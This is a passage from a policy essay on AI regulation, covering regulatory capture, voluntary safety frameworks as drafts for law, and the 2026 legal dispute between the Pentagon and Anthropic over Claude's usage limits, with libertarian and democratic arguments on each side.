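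Amodei's plan deals better with another of Sacks's complaints, his September objection to an approval process that would replace product liability. *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes the plan's provision that compliance with AI legislation would not protect companies from lawsuits. States could also pass stricter laws in most areas. A company that wanted the state to protect it would normally ask for the opposite. For a critic of compulsion, however, the plan adds layers of law, since developers would face federal rules, state rules and the courts.

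### Whether capture explains support for slowing down

Alex Tabarrok, a free-market economist at George Mason University, doubts, with good reason, that regulatory capture explains support for a pause. A firm that wants to capture its regulator asks for rules that hurt rivals more than itself, but a pause stops the leading firm's most valuable work and gives rivals time to catch up, unless the rules restrict them just as tightly. A leader could still benefit from a pause if it was running short of money or computing power.

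Capture also can't explain why so much of the public wants a pause. Ibrahim cites a *Politico* poll in six Western countries, with more than 2,000 respondents in each. In all six, more people wanted to pause the development of more advanced AI than to continue it, and 48 per cent of Americans wanted a pause. When the question mentioned falling behind other countries, 43 per cent of Americans would accept falling behind and 37 per cent would not. Companies may have frightened some of these people, as Sacks believes, but most of them have nothing to gain from Anthropic's market share.

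In 1983 the economist Bruce Yandle described how moral campaigners and profiteers can back the same law. Baptists wanted bars closed on Sundays for religious reasons, and bootleggers wanted them closed so they could sell more illegal drink. The bootleggers' profits didn't make the Baptists insincere, or show whether Sunday closing was wise. If Anthropic would gain from a rule, legislators should check its details carefully, but they would still need to ask whether the rule reduces the danger.

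Some people who want more regulation also make the charge of regulatory capture. Noah (2026), in *There’s a Right Way to Regulate AI—and a Very Wrong Way*, calls Trump a fool for saying that AI needs no regulation, but doesn't want to leave the solution to Anthropic and OpenAI. Karpf shares that distrust. Sacks sees the danger of capture as a reason not to create a new agency, but these writers conclude that someone other than the AI companies should write its rules.

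### Voluntary policies as drafts for law

SB 53 is good evidence that company policies become drafts for legislation. Its findings state that the major developers had "already voluntarily established" frameworks as best practice, and that a mandate was necessary because not every company reported consistently enough. The statute requires much of what those frameworks contained, such as capability thresholds, safeguards and protection for model weights.

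Amodei describes Anthropic's November measures as "first steps towards voluntarily following this framework" and hopes to formalise them over time. He calls the 14-day wait a first small step towards the speed limit he wants in law. Bores, Gounardes and colleagues (2026) likewise said in *A Joint Statement of State Legislative Sponsors of Frontier AI Safety Laws* that the joint pacing framework they requested from developers in September would not replace government action.

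Companies that write the first version of the standards also shape the law, so the worry about regulatory capture is more plausible than it would be if legislators started from nothing. SB 53 limits this danger by letting each company choose its own standards, but a federal law that copied one company's thresholds would lack that protection.

But the same history suggests that drafts can make laws milder. California's legislature first passed the much stricter SB 1047. After the governor vetoed it, legislators settled for a law that mostly requires large companies to do what the leading ones were already doing. A critic who cares about results might prefer that to a law written in a hurry after an accident. Someone who objects on grounds of rights would gain less, because the milder law still compels companies.

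Voluntary trials give legislators evidence where they would otherwise have to guess, and that evidence can also count against a law. Amodei calls the company's November measures experiments. If the 14-day wait turns out to slow research without making anyone safer, opponents of a 60-day rule will have better evidence than they have now.

Opponents of compulsion such as Thierer and Akintola also need voluntary policies, since they offer self-restraint as the alternative to law. If critics discourage every such policy because a legislator might copy it, the public must choose between regulation and no restraint at all. Critics would do better to support voluntary policies and oppose bills that copy them, though that is difficult when the company that wrote the policy is also lobbying for the bill.

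## The Pentagon's demand that Anthropic drop its usage limits

Safety laws use state power to make AI developers more careful. In early 2026 the Pentagon used it for the opposite purpose, to make Anthropic remove two limits on what the military could do with Claude. The dispute is therefore a real case of the direction test, in which someone who opposes compulsion on principle should side with the developer.

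### From contract talks to a blacklist

American intelligence and defence agencies began using Claude in 2024. Anthropic gave military users looser rules than ordinary customers, allowing work such as offensive cyber operations. But its rules always prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). For two years the Pentagon didn't treat these limits as a danger. It gave Anthropic a top-secret clearance after 18 months of vetting, and in July 2025 it signed an agreement worth up to $200 million.

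That autumn the Pentagon asked Anthropic to drop every limit and make Claude available to it "for all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of its remaining restrictions but kept these two. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, told officials that Claude wasn't reliable enough for lethal autonomous warfare, and that AI enables kinds of surveillance that existing law doesn't address. He repeatedly offered to help the Pentagon switch to another supplier.

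On February 24, 2026, Pete Hegseth, who heads the Pentagon, gave Amodei three days to accept its terms. Hegseth said that if Anthropic refused, the Pentagon would designate it a supply chain risk, or might use the Defense Production Act to make it provide Claude without the limits. Amodei refused publicly on February 26, writing that the company "cannot in good conscience" agree.

The next afternoon President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, but gave agencies such as the Pentagon six months to phase it out. He threatened "major civil and criminal consequences" if the company was unhelpful during that period. About an hour later, Hegseth told the Pentagon to designate Anthropic a supply chain risk and barred every company that does business with the military from "any commercial activity with Anthropic". He made the formal designation on March 3. Negotiations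 continued, and on March 4 Emil Michael, the official who had written the Pentagon's risk assessment two days earlier, emailed Amodei that the two sides were "very close" to a deal.

### What each power would have done

The Defense Production Act, passed in 1950, lets the president require companies to accept and prioritise orders for national defence. Hegseth threatened to declare Anthropic essential to national security and compel it to serve the military on the military's terms. He didn't carry out the threat, so no court has decided whether the act allows this. Under the act's regulations, a company may reject an order from a buyer who won't meet its regular terms of sale, and Anthropic could have argued that its usage policy was one of those terms.

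A supply chain designation does nearly the reverse, because it keeps a company's products out of government systems. The designation can make refusal expensive and discourage other companies from refusing, but it can't make Claude available for surveillance.

Hegseth relied on two laws. Section 3252 of the military code lets the Pentagon exclude a supplier from sensitive national security systems when "an adversary" might sabotage or "otherwise subvert" them. Congress wrote that section because it feared attacks on military networks through a global supply chain. The Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 gives officials a similar power, but its definition of the risk includes the broader phrase "otherwise manipulate".

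Section 3252 doesn't let the Pentagon exclude a company from other agencies or tell contractors whom they may deal with in unrelated business. The government's lawyers later conceded that no statute authorised Hegseth's ban on all commercial activity.

### Two courts, two answers

Anthropic filed two cases because challenges under the two laws go to different courts. The dates below come from the California order and the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's docket for *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*.

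| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| March 9 | Anthropic sues in California under section 3252 and in Washington under the 2018 act |
| March 24 | Judge Rita Lin hears arguments in California on whether to suspend the government's measures |
| March 26 | Lin suspends them while the case continues |
| April 8 | The federal appeals court in Washington refuses to suspend the exclusion under the 2018 act |
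| August 27 | Lin rules for Anthropic on almost every claim |
| September 25 | The Washington court rules for the Pentagon by two votes to one |
| October 13 | Anthropic asks the full Washington court to rehear the case |

Lin concluded that the government had punished Anthropic for criticising it. Hegseth had accused the company of "arrogance and betrayal", and Michael had cited Anthropic's "increasingly hostile manner through the press" in his four-page risk assessment. Lin also held that the government had violated due process by giving Anthropic no chance to answer before blacklisting it.

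Lin also thought the technical case was weak. Michael had warned that Anthropic might disable Claude in the middle of a military operation, but the company can't see, alter or shut down a model once the Pentagon has installed it. The government dropped this claim and argued instead that Anthropic might secretly poison a future model. Lin replied that the Pentagon tests every model before using it, and that any software supplier could in theory sabotage its product. In her view, section 3252 covers hidden sabotage by an enemy, not a supplier openly insisting on its contract terms.

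The D.C. Circuit acknowledged in April that Anthropic's refusal was the "impetus" for the exclusion, in an order reprinted in The Volokh Conspiracy's *D.C. Circuit Declines to Stay Department of War's "Supply-Chain Risk" Designation* (2026). But the judges didn't think this made the exclusion unlawful. In September the majority found "ample support" for the Pentagon's view that Claude posed a national security risk, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026). It also rejected Anthropic's free speech and due process claims.

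Much of the case depended on the meaning of "manipulate". Anthropic argued that the word implies bad intent. The majority read it as meaning only to arrange, operate or control something skilfully, and held that the law concerns "*what* Anthropic does, not *why* Anthropic does it", according to *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026) by CCIA, a technology trade association that supported Anthropic in court. Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented, writing that the law doesn't cover "a contractor's honest and upfront enforcement of restrictions", as quoted in ABC News' *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk* (2026).

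If the majority is right, the Pentagon could treat any supplier's usage policy as a supply chain risk once officials decided the terms were unreasonable. A developer that wanted to keep such terms might have to give up all military work, including work for the military's contractors.

The rulings can coexist because they concern different laws. The Pentagon may exclude Claude from its own supply chain, but Lin's ruling against the wider measures was still in effect when the Washington court decided its case. Anthropic's request for a rehearing was pending on November 20. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before*, expects the full court to grant it because the court has reversed rulings in the government's favour in three major cases since 2018, though that is a small sample.

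### The libertarian defence

The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, joined four other groups, including the Electronic Frontier Foundation and the Foundation for Individual Rights and Expression, in a brief supporting Anthropic. In a Cato statement explaining why, Thomas Berry, who directs the institute's constitutional studies centre, wrote that the Pentagon punished Anthropic because the company "refused to change its algorithm" and abandon its guidelines. He called the punishment retaliation against protected speech.

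Berry's argument seems to go further than Lin's ruling. He appears to regard the refusal to alter Claude as expression, which would protect a company that never spoke to a reporter. Lin relied on what Anthropic had told officials and the public about its limits. The government argued it would have acted the same way if Anthropic had refused in silence. Lin didn't believe this, but proving it would give a government a better defence against a claim of retaliation. The difference between Berry's argument and Lin's ruling could matter to a developer that quietly withheld a model.

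Free speech is also narrower than the principle most libertarians hold, which is that owners may choose their customers. They would defend a steel company that refused to supply a weapons factory, even if it gave no reason. But lawyers have a practical reason to argue from speech, because American courts protect it much more strongly than freedom of contract.

Jennifer Huddleston, a technology policy fellow at the Cato Institute, defended Anthropic's freedom to refuse without endorsing its reasons, writing that the Pentagon's retaliation should worry people "whether you agree or disagree with Anthropic's concerns". She warned in Cato's *Expert Available* (2026) that blacklisting one company would show others what the government was prepared to do to control their products, and that foreign governments might copy the tactic. She also argued that this would harm American AI development, so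 her objection concerns consequences as well as rights.

Huddleston (2026) supports some legal limits on AI. In *The AI Policy Questions in the Underlying Issues of the Anthropic-Pentagon Case*, she argues that Congress should decide the questions behind the dispute. She would stop agencies from bulk-buying personal data they couldn't otherwise obtain, and she thinks it reasonable to expect an accountable human to take part in any decision to kill. She points out that her surveillance proposals restrain the government's use of AI without restricting AI development. An opponent of state compulsion can support limits like these because they bind the state.

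Dean Ball, who helped write the administration's AI plan, called the government's actions "attempted corporate murder". The phrase fits Hegseth's ban on commercial activity better than it fits the loss of a contract. Anthropic depends on Amazon and Google for computing power, and both supply the military, so the ban, read literally, would have left the company struggling to run Claude. The Pentagon's own business was small by comparison, since an agreement worth $100 million a year is about 0.15 per cent of Anthropic's annualised revenue, which had reached $65 billion by August.

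Some groups have now opposed government compulsion both to add AI safeguards and to remove them, which is better evidence of principle than either position alone. Chamber of Progress, a technology industry association, opposed California's SB 53 and then joined Cato's brief. The Taxpayers Protection Alliance, a free-market group that had praised the Trump administration's AI policy framework, supported Anthropic against the same administration through its foundation. Chamber of Progress may simply be protecting technology companies from all government orders, but that motive doesn't explain the Alliance's position as easily.

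### Refusing a product and punishing its seller

Anyone who defends Anthropic's right not to sell should also accept that the Pentagon may decline to buy, and most of Anthropic's defenders do. After the March hearing, Huddleston noted in the Cato Institute's *Cato Expert* (2026) that suspending the designation "would not force the Pentagon to resume using Anthropic". Lin also wrote that the Pentagon was free to choose its supplier. The dispute is about what else the Pentagon may do to a company whose terms it dislikes.

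| Measure | Could a private buyer do the same? |
|---|---|
| End the contract and use a rival's model | Yes, if the contract allows it |
| Tell contractors not to use Claude in work for the Pentagon | Yes, by writing it into their contracts |
| Bar every federal agency from buying Claude | A company could do this across its own divisions |
| Bar contractors from all business with Anthropic | Possibly, by organising a boycott |
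| Threaten criminal consequences | No |
| Compel Anthropic to supply Claude | No |

The boycott is the hardest of these for libertarians to object to. A supermarket may normally refuse to buy from farmers who also supply its rival, and a strict believer in freedom of contract would defend its right to do so. They could still object to Hegseth's boycott on the grounds that the Pentagon spends money that taxpayers had to pay, and so can't claim an owner's freedom to choose whom to buy from.

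American law reaches a similar result for different reasons. A private buyer may drop a supplier for criticising it, but the government's power to do so is limited. Courts give the government more freedom when it manages its own employees and contractors than when it regulates the public. Lin held that Hegseth and Trump had gone beyond managing contracts, partly because the boycott covered business unrelated to the military and partly because they wanted to make an example of Anthropic. She added that the measures would fail even under the more lenient standard.

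The Pentagon's defenders have a better case for excluding Claude from its own systems. Joel Thayer of the America First Policy Institute, who filed the only outside brief for the government in the Washington case, agreed in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling* (2026) that a company may criticise the government and decline its business. But he thought Lin had given too little weight to the uncertainty created when an important supplier "reserves control over lawful military uses of its technology". A commander needs to know whether a tool will be available. That is a good reason to buy a different one, but it doesn't justify stopping a caterer at an army base from using Claude to plan menus.

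### Who should set the terms for national defence

Amy Zegart, a foreign policy scholar at the Hoover Institution, objected to Anthropic's position on democratic grounds. The economist David Henderson quotes her in *Should People Be Free To Deal with the Department of War?* as doubting that "one company, elected by nobody, with its own normative agenda" should dictate conditions for protecting American lives. She also objected that Anthropic's stance gave one billionaire an extraordinary say in national defence.

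This concern is serious because voters can remove a president who misuses surveillance but can't remove Amodei, who also has investors and foreign customers to think about. If every supplier added its own ethical code, soldiers would have to follow many sets of private rules that no legislature had approved. Michael claimed that at a meeting in December 2025, Anthropic's leaders said the Pentagon would have to call the company in real time to get an exception to a limit. A general would reasonably object to making such a call during a battle. But Lin found no evidence that Anthropic had sought control over operations beyond the usage limits.

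Henderson answers that Anthropic was only stating its own limits, and that the Pentagon could go elsewhere, as it did when OpenAI took Anthropic's place. He compares the company to a young person who decides not to join the army for fear of having to do something wrong. Nobody elected that person either, but few people think the choice is undemocratic. Henderson counts such refusals as an extra check on government, because a state can't fight without enough volunteers.

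The comparison is imperfect because one recruit makes almost no difference to an army, whereas only a few companies can build frontier models. Soldiers also can't choose which lawful orders to obey after they enlist. But Anthropic's two limits had always been in its terms for military users, so it was more like a recruit who enlisted for limited duties than a soldier who disobeyed orders.

Zegart's argument would be much stronger if every leading developer adopted the same limits. The Pentagon would then have no other supplier, and a few executives really would be setting military policy. But in February, Hegseth told Anthropic that he had "many other vendors to choose from".

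Her argument also shows who should decide how the military fights, but not whether a particular company must help. An elected government can decide to build a weapon and still have to find a willing manufacturer. Someone who thinks democracy requires Anthropic's cooperation should prefer the Defense Production Act, which Congress wrote to make companies supply the military, to a blacklist, which deprives the military of the product it was supposedly entitled to. Ball noticed the same contradiction in Hegseth's threats, since Hegseth would have stopped military suppliers from using Claude while insisting that the Pentagon use it.

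### Accelerationists and investors

Some advocates of faster technological progress sided with Anthropic. The Institute for Progress and Roots of Progress, which both promote innovation, joined the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, the venture capital firm Fifty Years, Ball and others in filing a brief supporting the company. These groups share the accelerationists' enthusiasm for growth but aren't part of e/acc, so their support is weak evidence of what that movement's members think.

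Other investors supported Anthropic in a separate brief. Many of them, such as Candide Group and Mission Driven Finance, invest for social benefit as well as profit, and they probably don't speak for Silicon Valley's most enthusiastic advocates of rapid AI development. Employees of OpenAI and Google also supported Anthropic in a personal capacity, though their employers compete with it.

It is unclear where Marc Andreessen or Guillaume Verdon stood on the February demand. Verdon later criticized Anthropic over its separate dispute with the administration about newer models.

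Accelerationist principles don't settle the dispute either. Andreessen's manifesto lists friendly fire among the causes of death that AI could reduce, and Trump and Hegseth said that Anthropic's limits endangered soldiers. Someone who accepted both claims would want the limits removed, whoever had imposed them. But Hegseth's boycott could have crippled one of the country's leading AI developers and slowed AI development. Verdon's distrust of centralised control gives him another reason to side with Anthropic.

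An accelerationist could therefore oppose the Pentagon's demand without objecting to coercion. Such a critic would object to compulsion on principle only if they still objected when the government could force the limits to be removed without harming Anthropic's research or sales.

### Limits on use and limits on pace

Anthropic's two limits didn't slow the development or release of any model. The military had used Claude for two years and could keep using it for almost everything else. The same month Anthropic refused to drop these limits under threat, it gave up most of its promise to pause development, without any government order. A critic who wants faster AI should have cared far more about the promise to pause.

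The content of the limits also makes this an easy case for libertarians. Most of them dislike mass surveillance, so they could defend Anthropic without defending a choice they thought foolish. A harder case would be a government order to release a finished model that a company wanted to hold back for 90 days. Huddleston and Henderson have both stated principles that would cover this, though applying them to a company that is withholding something useful is harder than stating them. Henderson writes that people should celebrate others' freedom to choose "even if people make choices that we wouldn't".

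In one respect, the case is closer to a dispute about pace. Amodei's main objection to autonomous weapons was that current models aren't reliable enough, which is the same kind of reason developers give for delaying a release. Either way, the government would be overriding a company's judgment that its own product isn't safe enough.

The legal protections would carry over only partly. Under Lin's reasoning, the government couldn't punish a developer for publicly explaining why it was waiting. A supply chain designation wouldn't work well against a model that nobody can buy, although officials could still use it against the company's older products. The Defense Production Act is more relevant because the government can use it to require a company to sell. The Act's regulations let a company reject an order for something it doesn't supply, but the government could argue that a finished model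 sitting on the company's servers is ready to supply.

The dispute may also influence other developers. Anthropic warned in its request for a rehearing that the September ruling exposes American companies to punishment for refusing Pentagon demands, according to Law360's *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*. A developer with military customers now has a reason to avoid publishing limits it might later have to defend, including promises to delay as well as bans on surveillance.
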